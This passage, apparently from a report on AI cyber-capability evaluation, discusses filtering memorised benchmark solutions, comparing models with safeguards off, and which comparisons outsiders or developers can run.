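Another option is to remove successes that look memorised after testing. For SWE-bench, Anthropic had Claude compare each repair with the official one and estimate how likely it was that the model had memorised it. At the company's reference setting, removing the suspect problems cut Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. CyberGym would allow a similar check against published proofs of concept, but a close match would not prove memorisation, because two people who understand a flaw may well write similar inputs.

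### Versions that don't refuse

If GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberBench with both models' safeguards off, refusals would explain its much lower score in ordinary use.

Switching off a filter outside the model leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so any difference in results comes from the filter. Anthropic also keeps a "helpful only" version of its models, without safeguards, during training. That version may have been trained somewhat differently, so it could also differ in skill or persistence. Equal scores on ordinary debugging tasks, which neither version should refuse, would suggest that any difference on security tasks comes from refusals.

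### Who could run these comparisons

Outsiders can run some of these experiments with a credit card, while others need material that developers keep to themselves.

| Comparison | Access needed | Published examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models crossed with scaffolds | Paid access to both models | General tests with and without tools, by Anthropic |
| Equal budgets | Paid access and a larger budget | Network attacks with up to 100 million tokens, by AISI |
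| Flaws newer than the training data | Paid access | The 12 newer contracts in SCONE-bench |
| Versions without refusals | The developer's permission | ExploitGym and Zero Energy |
| Checkpoints | The developer's saved copies, or an open model published with them | Two versions of Mythos Preview, by AISI |
| Paired runs | The ability to train the model, and ideally the developer's own checkpoints and tasks | Small open models; in part, Opus 4.7 and GPT-6 Cyber |
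| Tracing training examples | The parameters and the training data | Only the simpler text search, for CharXiv, by Anthropic |

Developers would not have to release any of this material publicly. AISI already tests models before launch, so a company could give it several checkpoints and describe the training between them. A paired run would take more computation, because the company would have to train a copy it didn't intend to sell. It could reduce the extra computation by copying the model late in training and training each copy only briefly after that, but this would measure only what a little extra security training adds to a model that may already have had a lot.
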